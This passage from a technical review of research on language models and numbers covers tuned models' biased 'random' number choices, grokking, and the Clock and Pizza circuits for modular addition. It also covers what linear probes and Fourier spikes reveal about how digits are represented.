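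An earlier study found the same difference in a larger model. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts collected 1,500 answers between 0 and 10 from each of several 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At each size, the base model's answers were much closer to uniform than those of the four tuned versions. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing bias toward it. The answers from every 70-billion-parameter version were further from uniform than those from its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

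Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem either. West and Potts raised it until the tuned models' next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but much of the added variety went to tokens that weren't valid answers, and the numbers remained less uniform than the base model's. Ansari's calculations also indicate that the bias is in the model, since a common setting that discards the least likely tokens added only 0.035 to the typical distance.

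### How people choose

People also favour 7. In a 1976 study that Ansari uses for comparison, the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. In their combined results from this and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous, and that 7 is the only number without an obvious pattern. The numbers 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is in the middle, and the even numbers form a familiar series, as do 3, 6 and 9.

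*Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (2024) reports that 7's share of answers fell to 16.6% when the experimenters mentioned it as an example. This result supports this account, because if people simply said whatever came to mind, hearing 7 should have made them more likely to say it.

Tuned models can be far more predictable than people. When Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10, it answered 7 in 97% of 200 calls. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

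The models only partly follow the pattern that Kubovy and Psotka describe. Like people, tuned models avoid the ends of the range. Their preference for odd numbers is consistent only between 1 and 100, where it appeared in 27 of Ansari's 33 tests, and they hardly avoid the middle. Kubovy and Psotka's proposed process of elimination would rule out some of the models' favourites. The most common favourite between 1 and 20 was 14, which is even, and another favourite, 42, is even and a multiple of 3. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the popularity of 42 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it is the answer to the meaning of life.

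People may avoid round numbers too, although Ansari found no human counterpart to the models' avoidance of them. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's online survey of about 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The participants weren't a representative sample, but the pattern matches that of the tuned models.

People asked for a series of random numbers repeat themselves too rarely, and West and Potts found the same in tuned models. When asked for ten numbers between 0 and 10, these models most often gave no repeats. Truly random sequences most often had three repeats, as did the base models' sequences.

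### Do the favourites mirror the training text?

If a model chose numbers in proportion to their frequency in its training text, it would mostly give small ones. Numbers in many kinds of text follow Benford's law, under which the share that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or 30% for 1 and 6% for 7. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted the digits in OLMo 2's training text and found that they closely matched the law.

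A model that followed these frequencies would answer 1 about five times as often as 7. Coronado-Blázquez points out that models almost never answer 1, although Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did in Japanese. The OLMo 2 results are even harder to reconcile with the idea. Its training text is heavily skewed towards small digits, but the base version of OLMo-2 7B gave the most uniform answers of any model in Ansari's comparison. Benford's law concerns first digits, so it gives only a rough prediction for whole numbers up to 30. Even so, the skew in the text clearly did not carry over into the model's choices.

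More specifically, models may learn their preferences from the numbers people give when asked for a random one. Training text contains some of these exchanges, which may explain why 7 was the top answer between 1 and 10 for 11 of 16 base models. But the preference was usually weak before tuning, so most of the concentration in tuned models' answers needs another explanation.

Models may learn the human habit of avoiding round numbers and the ends of a range from their tuning data. Developers train them on example conversations, and the people or models that wrote these may have picked numbers that look random. Ansari considers this explanation natural but did not test it, saying that the tuning data is not public for any of the models. That is incorrect for OLMo-2, whose developers have released the whole training pipeline, as Jang and colleagues note.

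Alternatively, tuning may reduce variety in general. Developers usually reward single answers, so a model does well by always giving the one that scores best. In OLMo-2, the average distance on the five tasks rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Further ordinary training did not raise the distance in Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 0.168 after trillions of extra tokens, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the version tuned to follow instructions.

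The loss of variety also affects choices that don't involve favourite numbers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, even though it gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. A general loss of variety would explain why one answer dominates, but not why that answer is 7, 17 or 42. The preference for those numbers may come from human habits in the training or tuning data.

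### Attempts to trace the bias

Two recent studies have looked for the source, one in the tuning data and one inside the model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo 3 7B, whose tuning data is public. After training on example answers, the model gave 42 in 73% of direct requests for a random number. When the same question came up in 30 everyday settings, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, the model gave 42 in 13% of its answers, and its most common answer was 3.

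Vo and colleagues made the same comparison for 4,442 arbitrary choices, including choices of butterflies and numbers. Biases that disappeared when the setting changed affected 8.0% of questions in the base model, 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.9% after the last stage of tuning. Biases that remained rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of questions. This suggests that tuning mostly ties answers to particular kinds of request. The researchers searched the tuning data for examples that could explain 1,590 biased answers but could trace only a small fraction to a single example. The rest may come from many examples combined or from the general loss of variety.

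Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied the internals of three Qwen3 models. Their results also show that a model's answer depends heavily on the wording of the request. Qwen3 4B gave 17 a probability of 98% in Ansari's test, but when Huang and Liu asked for a number between 1 and 30 in twelve new ways, it answered 17 only once and 15 five times.

Before trying these wordings, the researchers had searched the later layers of Qwen3 4B for neurons that affect the choice. When they set one neuron to zero, the share of 17 among answers between 1 and 40 rose from 2% to 77%, averaged over 16 wordings not used to find the neuron. Setting any of 100 other neurons to zero raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The first neuron's normal activity evidently makes 17 less likely in this range.

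The neuron may not be the source of the preference. Huang and Liu took its activation from prompts that asked for every number to be equally likely and inserted it into ordinary requests. On average, this barely moved the answers towards those the model gave when asked to make every number equally likely, so most of the difference between the two requests must depend on other parts of the model. Researchers do not yet know where the preference comes from or which components together produce it.

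### What the bias implies about arithmetic

A model that always picks 17 when asked for a random number may still add well. Many numbers are acceptable answers to that request, so the model's biases determine which one it gives. In "36+59=", the two numbers determine the answer. A bias toward 17 is therefore not evidence that the model recalls sums rather than computing them.

Huang and Liu's neuron provides a limited test of how far the two tasks overlap. They set it to zero while Qwen3 4B worked on 571 problems with answers between 1 and 30, including additions, subtractions and simple equations. The probability of the correct answer changed by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It changed by more than 5 points on 3.4% of the problems, and by 62 points on one. Many of these were equations on which two answers were nearly tied, and changing comparison neurons had similar effects. The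 neuron may have mattered there only because a small disturbance is enough to decide between nearly tied answers.

Digit preferences learned in training can still affect a model's calculations when it is uncertain of the answer. Shao and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and five other open models a set of calculations in which every digit from 0 to 9 was correct equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral wrote, instead of the expected 10%. When Mistral made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small, in a pattern close to Benford's law. The researchers traced this bias mainly to neurons in the late MLP layers, and removing a few of them corrected some of the errors.

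Number frequency is therefore reflected in models' wrong answers to calculations, even though it doesn't explain why they choose 7 and 42 when asked for a random number. But these errors, like the effect of number frequency on accuracy, are compatible with both recall and computation.

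## Small networks that learn modular addition exactly

Researchers have had more success telling recall from computation in networks that they train from scratch on one task and that are small enough to reverse-engineer. The task they have studied most is modular addition, written (*a* + *b*) mod *p*, which gives the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by the modulus *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, *p* is 12 and 10 + 3 is 1.

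Modular addition with a modulus of 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. Each number is one token, and an untrained network has no information about the number's size or digits. It has to learn from the sums alone that 6 comes after 5.

### Perfect on the training sums, lost on the rest

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training examples right. On the other half of the table, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the examples right. They named this delayed generalization "grokking".

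Grokking doesn't always happen. On a more complicated operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised its training examples and never generalised within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table. On easier operations with plenty of training examples, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose at almost the same time.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on about 3,830 sums modulo 113, or 30% of the total. Accuracy on these sums soon reached 100%. Accuracy on the remaining 8,900 or so stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then rose to nearly 100%.

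A network that only stored answers from training could not answer all the unseen sums correctly. Even if it treated 7+8 and 8+7 as the same sum, it would have answers for only about 30% of the unseen sums, because the rest do not appear in the training set in either order.

### Adding angles

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses what later researchers call the Clock algorithm. It has three steps.

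The embedding turns each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where the frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go round the circle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on the circle. This is a Fourier feature, a pair of directions whose values repeat with period *T* = *p*/*k*.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, they make use of two identities from school trigonometry:

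cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The result is the point at the sum of the two angles. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the network needs no separate step for totals that exceed the modulus.

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

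The values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) never change, so the network can store them in its weights. The correct answer scores cos(0) = 1, and every other candidate scores less.

For 7 + 8 modulo 10 with *k* = 1, each number is 36° further round the circle than the one before, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.309, −0.951). The first identity gives −0.095 − 0.905 = −1, and the second gives −0.294 + 0.294 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which matches the sum of the angles, 252° + 288° = 540°, or one full turn plus 180°. Since 180° is five steps of 36°, the answer is 5. That candidate scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.809, and the opposite candidate, 0, scores −1.

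### Why the network uses several circles

Modulo 113, neighbouring numbers on the circle are only 3.2° apart. The two wrong answers beside the correct one score cos(2π/113) = 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a slight imprecision could put one of them ahead. Because 113 is prime, a different frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, which puts two other wrong answers beside the correct one with the same score.

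The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. The correct answer gets the maximum score on every circle, while a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 above and 16 below the correct one, score 2.59.

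Which frequencies a network uses seems to depend largely on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention, mainly with a modulus of 23. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies, and training strengthens the one that starts largest and best aligned until it dominates. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but many neurons with the same frequency and different starting angles cancel one another's noise, much as a majority vote cancels individual errors.

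### Removing and replacing parts

Circles in the weights are not enough to show that the network uses them. For instance, the network's embeddings contain a sixth strong frequency that plays no significant part in later layers, though a probe for that frequency would probably have found it.

Nanda and colleagues therefore altered the trained network and measured its loss (lower is better). If their explanation is right, ten directions in the MLP's output should matter, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies.

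| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that encode the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*) | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions makes the network worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions halves the full network's loss, which suggests that the rest of the MLP's output is mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores also makes the network noticeably worse, while removing any other frequency does no harm.

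These tests establish more than a probe could. Removing the ten directions shows that the network needs them, and keeping only those directions shows that they are enough. The researchers also replaced most of the neurons with formulas for what they compute, without reducing accuracy. If the network had stored each answer separately, there would be no reason to expect a few sine waves to produce them all. The formulas are approximate, accounting for 93% to 98% of the variation along the ten directions. The researchers checked one network in the most detail and found broadly consistent results in other small transformers.

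### Three phases of training

The same method works on snapshots from earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from each snapshot to see how far its answers to the training sums depended on them. They also kept only those frequencies, to see how well the unfinished circuit worked by itself. Training fell into three phases:

- *Memorisation*, up to epoch 1,400. The network learned its training sums without using the five frequencies.
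- *Circuit formation*, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Its results on seen and unseen sums hardly changed, but its answers to the training sums came to depend more and more on the five frequencies.
- *Cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The memorised answers faded, and performance on unseen sums improved suddenly.

The sudden improvement thus came after thousands of epochs of gradual change. For much of that time the network both recalled memorised answers and computed with a general procedure that was still developing, but its accuracy did not reflect the procedure.

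The researchers attribute the change mainly to weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. The Clock circuit computes every sum with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example, so it can't be the only possible cause.

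Networks can find a general solution without memorising first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. For each size, they measured how long the network took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Smaller networks memorised slowly and found the general solution first, with no delay between success on seen and unseen examples. Larger ones memorised faster and showed grokking. The size at which memorising became faster than finding the general solution roughly predicted where consistent grokking began, with a systematic error.

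Some of the networks that generalised immediately had more than enough capacity to store all their training answers. The capacity to memorise a table is therefore weak evidence that a network has memorised it. This applies to Llama 3 8B, which certainly has enough capacity to memorise a table of two-digit sums.

### The Pizza algorithm

Adding angles requires a network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The attention layer can help, because the weight it gives each position depends on the numbers there. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 with and without this help. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention that always weighted the two numbers equally. Both kinds could learn the task perfectly.

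The networks with constant attention also placed numbers on circles, but they took the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2) )

The part in brackets depends only on *a* + *b* and gives a direction. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre and, when negative, moves the point to the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which give the Pizza algorithm its name.

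In the modulo 10 example, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is directly below the centre, at 270°. The midpoint of 2 and 3, whose sum is also 5, is directly above it, at 90°. Doubling either angle gives 180°, the position of 5. The MLP can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, so the network doesn't have to multiply the two inputs together. The score for a candidate *c* is then

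|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, which makes some sums hard to distinguish. The numbers 0 and 5 are on opposite sides, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is also the centre, so a network with only this circle could not distinguish 0 + 5 from 1 + 6, even though the sums are 5 and 7. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers cause a similar problem. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one of these networks to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%.

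The extra factor lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer did not depend on the distance between the numbers in this way.

Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had purely circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks computed the sums. Perfect accuracy on unseen sums is good evidence that a network has learned a general procedure, but it doesn't show which one.

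### One template for different circuits

Some of these differences may matter less than they seem to. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all follow one template, based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

The theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

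A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks use an approximate version of the same method. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets, and the correct answer is the one that best fits them all. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed the pattern in networks with one to four layers and with prime and non-prime moduli.

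On this account, a single neuron looks much like a partial rule, but the network as a whole still follows a general procedure, because its sets all come from a few circles that apply to every pair of numbers. Finding neurons that each favour a range of answers therefore does not rule out a general procedure.

The template is broad enough that two networks can fit it and still add the two numbers in different ways. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

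*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, suggests that even this difference is small. The researchers compared hundreds of networks trained to add modulo 59 and reanalysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both types, the inputs to the MLP neurons formed nearly the same disc, as if the network had added the two points, and the neurons' activity depended on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence as typical of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

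These researchers disagree about the middle step, in which the network combines two points into one. Their disagreement doesn't affect the main ablation results, which concern the MLP's output and the final scores. They all agree that the networks represent numbers by sines and cosines and combine several frequencies to single out the answer.

### Multiplication as addition

Small transformers also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found no comparable structure. The embeddings seemed to use every frequency at once. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that the structure appears when the numbers are reordered.

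The order comes from discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their logarithms to get 5 and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. Multiplication modulo *p*, leaving out 0, is therefore addition modulo *p* − 1 with the numbers renamed. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network that receives numbers only as unrelated symbols.

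Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues on 30% of the products of nonzero numbers modulo 113. It memorised them by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. When the numbers were ordered by their discrete logarithms, 496 of the 512 neurons had a single clear frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and four frequencies dominated the embeddings. Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of repeated training runs modulo 113.

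The evidence is weaker than for addition, because it consists of patterns in the weights and activity, and Nguyen reports no ablations. It is still a useful warning about negative results, because a network's orderly method can look like noise to researchers who describe its numbers in the wrong way.

### One adder for numbers and variables

A general procedure for addition should also work when the numbers are given indirectly. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested this with a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. Some prompts contained plain sums, and others used letters for one or both numbers, as in "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where the answer is 36.

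The researchers withheld about 30% of number pairs from training in every form, so if they withheld 1+3, they also withheld "c=1, c+3". The network got 99.4% of the withheld sums right. They also kept certain letters out of one of the two positions in the sum during training, and the network correctly solved 99.6% of the problems that put those letters in that position.

The attention heads look up the number assigned to each letter. In the first layer, they copy information about each letter to the number that follows it, and information about the two items to be added to the equals sign. In the second layer, they use this information to find the matching numbers and copy them to the equals sign. The MLP then receives nearly the same vector for "b+19" as for "17+19" when b is 17, and its neurons have the sine and cosine pattern found in other modular addition networks.

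To test this explanation, Exoo and colleagues ran the addition part alone, feeding it the second layer's copies of each pair of numbers. It got 99.94% of all 3,481 sums right. The network had learned to add before it could look up letters reliably, so it connected the lookup to an existing adder. The detailed analysis covers one training run, although accuracy followed a similar course in a second.

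This network must recall the value of *b* from the prompt and then compute a sum that may not have been in its training data. A correct answer alone would not show which step used recall and which used computation.

### What carries over to language models

These experiments show that ordinary training can lead a transformer to replace memorised answers with a general procedure. Of the four accounts of how a model could reach 95, the results fit the one in which it uses a general procedure within a limited range, since each network works with only one modulus.

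These results don't show that a model trained on ordinary text does the same. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on a single table 40,000 times. A language model trains on most of its text about once, and sums are a tiny part of that text. Learning to add perfectly may also improve its predictions less if stored answers and rough rules already cover most of the sums in its training text. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

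Ordinary addition also differs from modular addition because its totals keep growing instead of wrapping round a circle. A single circle with a period of 10 puts 5 and 95 at the same position, so a language model that used circles would need other periods, or some other representation of size, to tell them apart. Researchers have since looked for Clock-like addition in large models, and for carrying in small networks that read numbers digit by digit.

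Some evidence suggests that language models also generalise late, as the small networks do. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, analysed ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped the training text by when the model's loss on it levelled off, and matched each group with similar test questions. In mathematics, as in other subjects, the model often began to answer the matching questions correctly only well after its loss on the related text had stopped falling. This happened at different times for different groups, so the model did not generalise all at once.

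The comparison with small networks is loose. Li and colleagues count a text as memorised when the model predicts it well and keeps doing so, but a model can do that without storing the text. They also did not look for an addition circuit. But if the pattern extends to arithmetic, a language model could already have a general procedure for some sums while still relying on stored answers or partial rules for others.

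## How language models represent numbers, and what a probe can prove

A language model that added with circles would also need to represent a number's size. Probes of open models have found a rough line, along which a number's vector moves as the number gets larger, and a set of circles that record the number's digits. Together, the line and circles could specify a number exactly, but a successful probe cannot show whether the models use them to add.

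### A rough line for size

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits to two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. They trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, a scale on which the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The predictions correlated closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the number. For a number near 5,000, the probe usually missed by more than 50, so a model that had only this linear encoding could not add exactly.

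Part of the signal could come from the number's length, which dominated the probe's predictions in the first layer of Llama 2 7B. But *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that length matters less than size. The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between number vectors, while digit count explained 8% to 15%.

At least one model uses such a line to compare numbers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) tested how the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The number vectors lay along a curve, but moving them along a single straight direction was enough to change the model's choice. One attention head copies the first number's size to the second number's position, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. MLP neurons then compare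 the sizes within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results. The paper limits its conclusion to comparison and notes that addition may use more of the curved structure.

### Circles for digits

Models' arithmetic mistakes are evidence that they represent numbers digit by digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) gives the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. If a model represented the total as a point on a line, a little noise would produce answers such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva argue that models more often write something like 633 or 823, which has one wrong digit.

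When Llama 3 8B was tested on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

Llama 3 8B also compared numbers in a way that a line doesn't predict. It chose the wrong number 6% of the time when two numbers below 1,000 differed only in the last digit, and 8% of the time when they differed only in the hundreds digit, which put them at least 100 apart. This seems to conflict with the line in Qwen2.5, but the two models may compare numbers differently. The Qwen2.5 study used only two-digit numbers, and Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for each digit, while Llama 3 uses a single token for 121.

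To look for digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit place. Each probe mapped the model's vector to a point on a circle with a position for each digit from 0 to 9. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. From layer 3 onwards, the probes read every digit correctly for an average of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 5, accuracy fell to 67% and 72%. No other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16%. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

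The vectors may still determine the whole number despite that last failure. Neighbouring numbers on a circle with 2,000 positions are only 0.18° apart, while neighbouring digits on a ten-position circle are 36° apart, so an error too small to change the digit reading can ruin the whole-number reading. The probe that Kadlčík and colleagues used on embeddings avoids this problem by combining waves of many periods. In most of the models they tested, it identified numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly, including numbers not seen in training. It scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so the probe was not producing the pattern by itself.

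OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings hardly show the wave pattern, and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of sums wrong when adding two numbers below 500. Accurate addition evidently doesn't require this pattern in the embeddings.

The texts used to train a probe also affect what it finds. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that, in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on numbers in ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to sentences. Most studies of number representation have used only arithmetic prompts or isolated numbers, so their results may apply more narrowly than they appear to.

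### What a Fourier spike measures

Many researchers have looked for circles without training a probe, by searching for repeating patterns in the embeddings. A list of how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a large collection of text has a bump every ten places, because round numbers are common. Fourier analysis measures how much of the variation repeats at each period, and these bumps produce a peak at *T* = 10. Such a peak is called a Fourier spike.

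An embedding has many coordinates, so the calculation treats each coordinate as a list of its own and adds up the results. If *e*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n*, and there are *N* numbers, the strength of the pattern at frequency ν = 1/*T* is ‖*F*_ν‖², where

*F*_ν = (1/√*N*) × Σ *e*(*n*) e^(−2πiν*n*)

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign a fixed vector to each word. The table of number frequencies, which involves no model, had the same spikes.

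The frequency table illustrates why a spike is weak evidence. Knowing that a number appears 40,000 times in a corpus doesn't reveal its last digit. To find out which systems did record the last digit, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They then trained linear probes to read *n* mod *T* from the embeddings. They scored the probes by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

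κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

A probe that guesses scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. At *T* = 10, where the remainder is the last digit, the transformer scored 85, so its probe was right about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recent network that keeps a running summary of the text, scored 78. An LSTM, an older network of the same general kind, scored at chance, even though its spike at *T* = 10 was larger than the transformer's. The frequency table also scored at chance.

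### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues explain this result with a theorem. It sorts the numbers into *T* classes by their remainder, so that with *T* = 10 all the numbers ending in 7 form one class. Let μ_r be the average embedding of class *r*, and μ the average of all the embeddings. The total power at period *T* and its harmonics is

Φ_T = ‖*F*_{1/T}‖² + ‖*F*_{2/T}‖² + … + ‖*F*_{(T−1)/T}‖²

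and it determines how far apart the class averages are:

(1/*T*) × Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖² = Φ_T / *N*

If Φ_T is zero, all the classes have the same average embedding, and a linear probe trained by logistic regression, as theirs were, does no better than chance. Some power at these periods is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient. For any value of Φ_T and any margin ε > 0, there are embeddings with at least that much power on which no linear classifier has accuracy above 1/*T* + ε.

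The proof uses a simple construction, in which each embedding is a single number:

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (the remaining digits)

For 347, the last digit is 7 and the remaining digits are 34. With *A* = 5, two choices of *B* give these positions:

| Number | Position when *B* = 0.03 | Position when *B* = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35.00 | 35 |
| 8 | 40.00 | 40 |
| 347 | 36.02 | 1,089 |
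| 348 | 41.02 | 1,094 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |
| 998 | 42.97 | 3,109 |
| Average of all numbers ending in 7 | 36.49 | 1,569.5 |
| Average of all numbers ending in 8 | 41.49 | 1,574.5 |

In both columns the two averages are 5 apart, so the spike at *T* = 10 is the same size. When *B* is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly. When *B* is 31, each class is spread over more than 3,000 units and overlaps all the others, so no linear classifier can get more than 10.9% of the last digits right.

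Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can search for a direction in which the classes separate. How well it can do depends on the largest value, over all directions *v*, of

(spread of the class averages along *v*) / (spread within the classes along *v*)

In the LSTM this value was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The LSTM had a periodic signal, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured it. When the researchers added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer added its output to a running total as in a transformer, kappa at *T* = 10 rose from chance to 39.

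Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, for inferring too much from spikes. The criticism is weaker for the modular addition work, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies from their network and measured how much worse it performed.

Released language models do much better than the LSTM. In eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, kappa was above 98 for periods of 2, 5 and 10. Llama 3 8B also scored 99.8 for remainders after division by 3 but was at chance for 7. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the eight, scored 84.4 for 7.

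### Which features of text make digits readable

The researchers then altered the training data to see what the transformer needs in order to learn readable digits. In some versions they changed the numbers in the text, and in others they left the text unchanged but restricted which tokens the transformer could connect.

| Change to the training | κ at *T* = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers within reach of one another | 77.2 |
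| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers within reach of one another | 53.0 |
| Each number cut off from all other numbers | 45.0 |
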